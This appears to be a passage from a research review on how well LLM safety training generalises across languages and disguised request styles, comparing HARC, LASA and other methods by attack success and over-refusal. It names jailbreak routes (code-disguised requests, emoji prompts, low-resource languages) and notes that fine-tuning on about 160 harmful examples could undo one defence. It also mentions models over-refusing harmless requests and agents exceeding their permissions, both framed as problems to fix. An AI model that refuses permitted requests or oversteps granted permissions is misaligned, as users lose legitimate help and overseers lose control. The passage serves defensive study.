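On the three kinds of attack that don't use code, ordinary refusal training reduced Llama's average attack success from 46% to 6%, and HARC reduced it to 3%. Ordinary training therefore generalised well to reworded requests, but it also made Llama refuse many more harmless ones. HARC's main advantage in Llama is that it makes the model refuse more selectively, as would be expected if it tied refusal more closely to harm.

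HARC did little against requests disguised as code, which produce almost no harm signal for it to strengthen. It also raises the harmfulness score itself on harmful requests, so some of its success may come from better recognition of harm. Chua and colleagues did not test HARC against attackers who know about it, and someone with access to the weights could undo it by fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples.

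### Consistency across languages

The clearest tests of whether safety training carries over to new forms train a model in some languages and test it in others. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports that refusal training in English alone does not ensure safety in other European languages, and that refusals transfer better between related languages such as Polish and Czech. Related languages share vocabulary and also have similar internal representations, so this pattern is consistent with safety training attaching to either surface features or meaning. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) addresses the limited transfer by generating safety data in many languages and checking that translations preserve harmful intent.

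Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, instead tried to attach safety to meaning shared across languages. They looked for the layer where activations group most strongly by a request's meaning and least by its language. In seven models, this layer was 44% to 68% of the way through the network, which roughly matches the translation experiments. They trained a small classifier at that layer to recognise harmful requests in English, Chinese and Korean, then trained the model to use the classifier's output when replying.

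Before training, Qwen2.5 7B gave harmful replies to 56% of a set of harmful requests in Swahili, which was not one of the three training languages. LASA reduced this to 13%, but with six other methods trained on the same three languages it was between 44% and 57%. One of the six, *MPO* (2025), trains the model to show the same preference for safe over unsafe replies in other languages as in its dominant language. In Llama 3.1 8B, the other methods reduced the figure from 46% to between 19% and 38%, and LASA reduced it to 8%. Ordinary safety training can therefore reduce harmful replies in a language it did not include, but it does so unevenly.

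In Llama, the classifier worked better at the chosen layer than at the last layer. Average attack success across languages and test sets was 2.8% at the chosen layer, 8.0% at the last layer, and 4.4% with the best ordinary method. This is good evidence that a harm signal in the middle layers carries over to new languages and that ordinary safety training doesn't fully use it. But the main results cover only attack success and general ability, so they don't show whether the model also refuses harmless Swahili requests that sound alarming.

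LASA did worse when models had to infer the harm. On emoji prompts whose meaning was far from that of the equivalent text, attacks succeeded 11% of the time with LASA, 33% with the original model and 4% with one of the ordinary methods. A signal shared across languages may not help if the model works out the meaning only in later layers or while writing its reply.

*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) trains internal pathways that are important for safety in several languages. Training in high-resource languages alone reduced the attack success rate in Gemma 2 9B to 1.16% on a multilingual version of AdvBench. The paper reports no excessive refusal of harmless requests, including those in XSTest.

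### What generalisation to unseen styles would show

A hundred pairs of prompts are far too few to teach a model what harm is in every style. If such training restores refusals in a style left out of the training, and the model still answers harmless requests in that style, the model must already have had a harm signal that covers the style, and the training would only have connected refusal to that signal. This resembles the finding that one or two examples were often enough to reset a threshold in a low-resource language.

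The condition about harmless requests is essential, because a model could also generalise by refusing anything that looks like an attack. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) studied OLMoE, a model that sends each token through a few of many small subnetworks. Training on one kind of attack transferred little to others. Training on a mixture of attacks raised safety scores from 0.20–0.25 to 0.87–0.99 on three kinds of attack with new harmful requests. But all the subnetworks selected for training were in layer 5 or earlier, before the depth at which other models represent shared meaning, so the model may have learned to detect features that attacks have in common.

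If safety training failed to generalise to a new style, the result would be harder to interpret. The harmfulness signal might be missing in that style, as it seems to be for requests disguised as code, or it might be present but training might have tied refusal to something else. Measuring the harmfulness score before training would distinguish these cases.

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), a study of agents, offers a useful model for such a test. It trained agents to stay within the permissions they had received while completing profitable tasks. The training also reduced violations when the researchers reworded the permission, and when they replaced an overall allowance with a separate limit for each account. When they widened the permission, the agents used the extra room, which agents that had only learned to be cautious would not have done.
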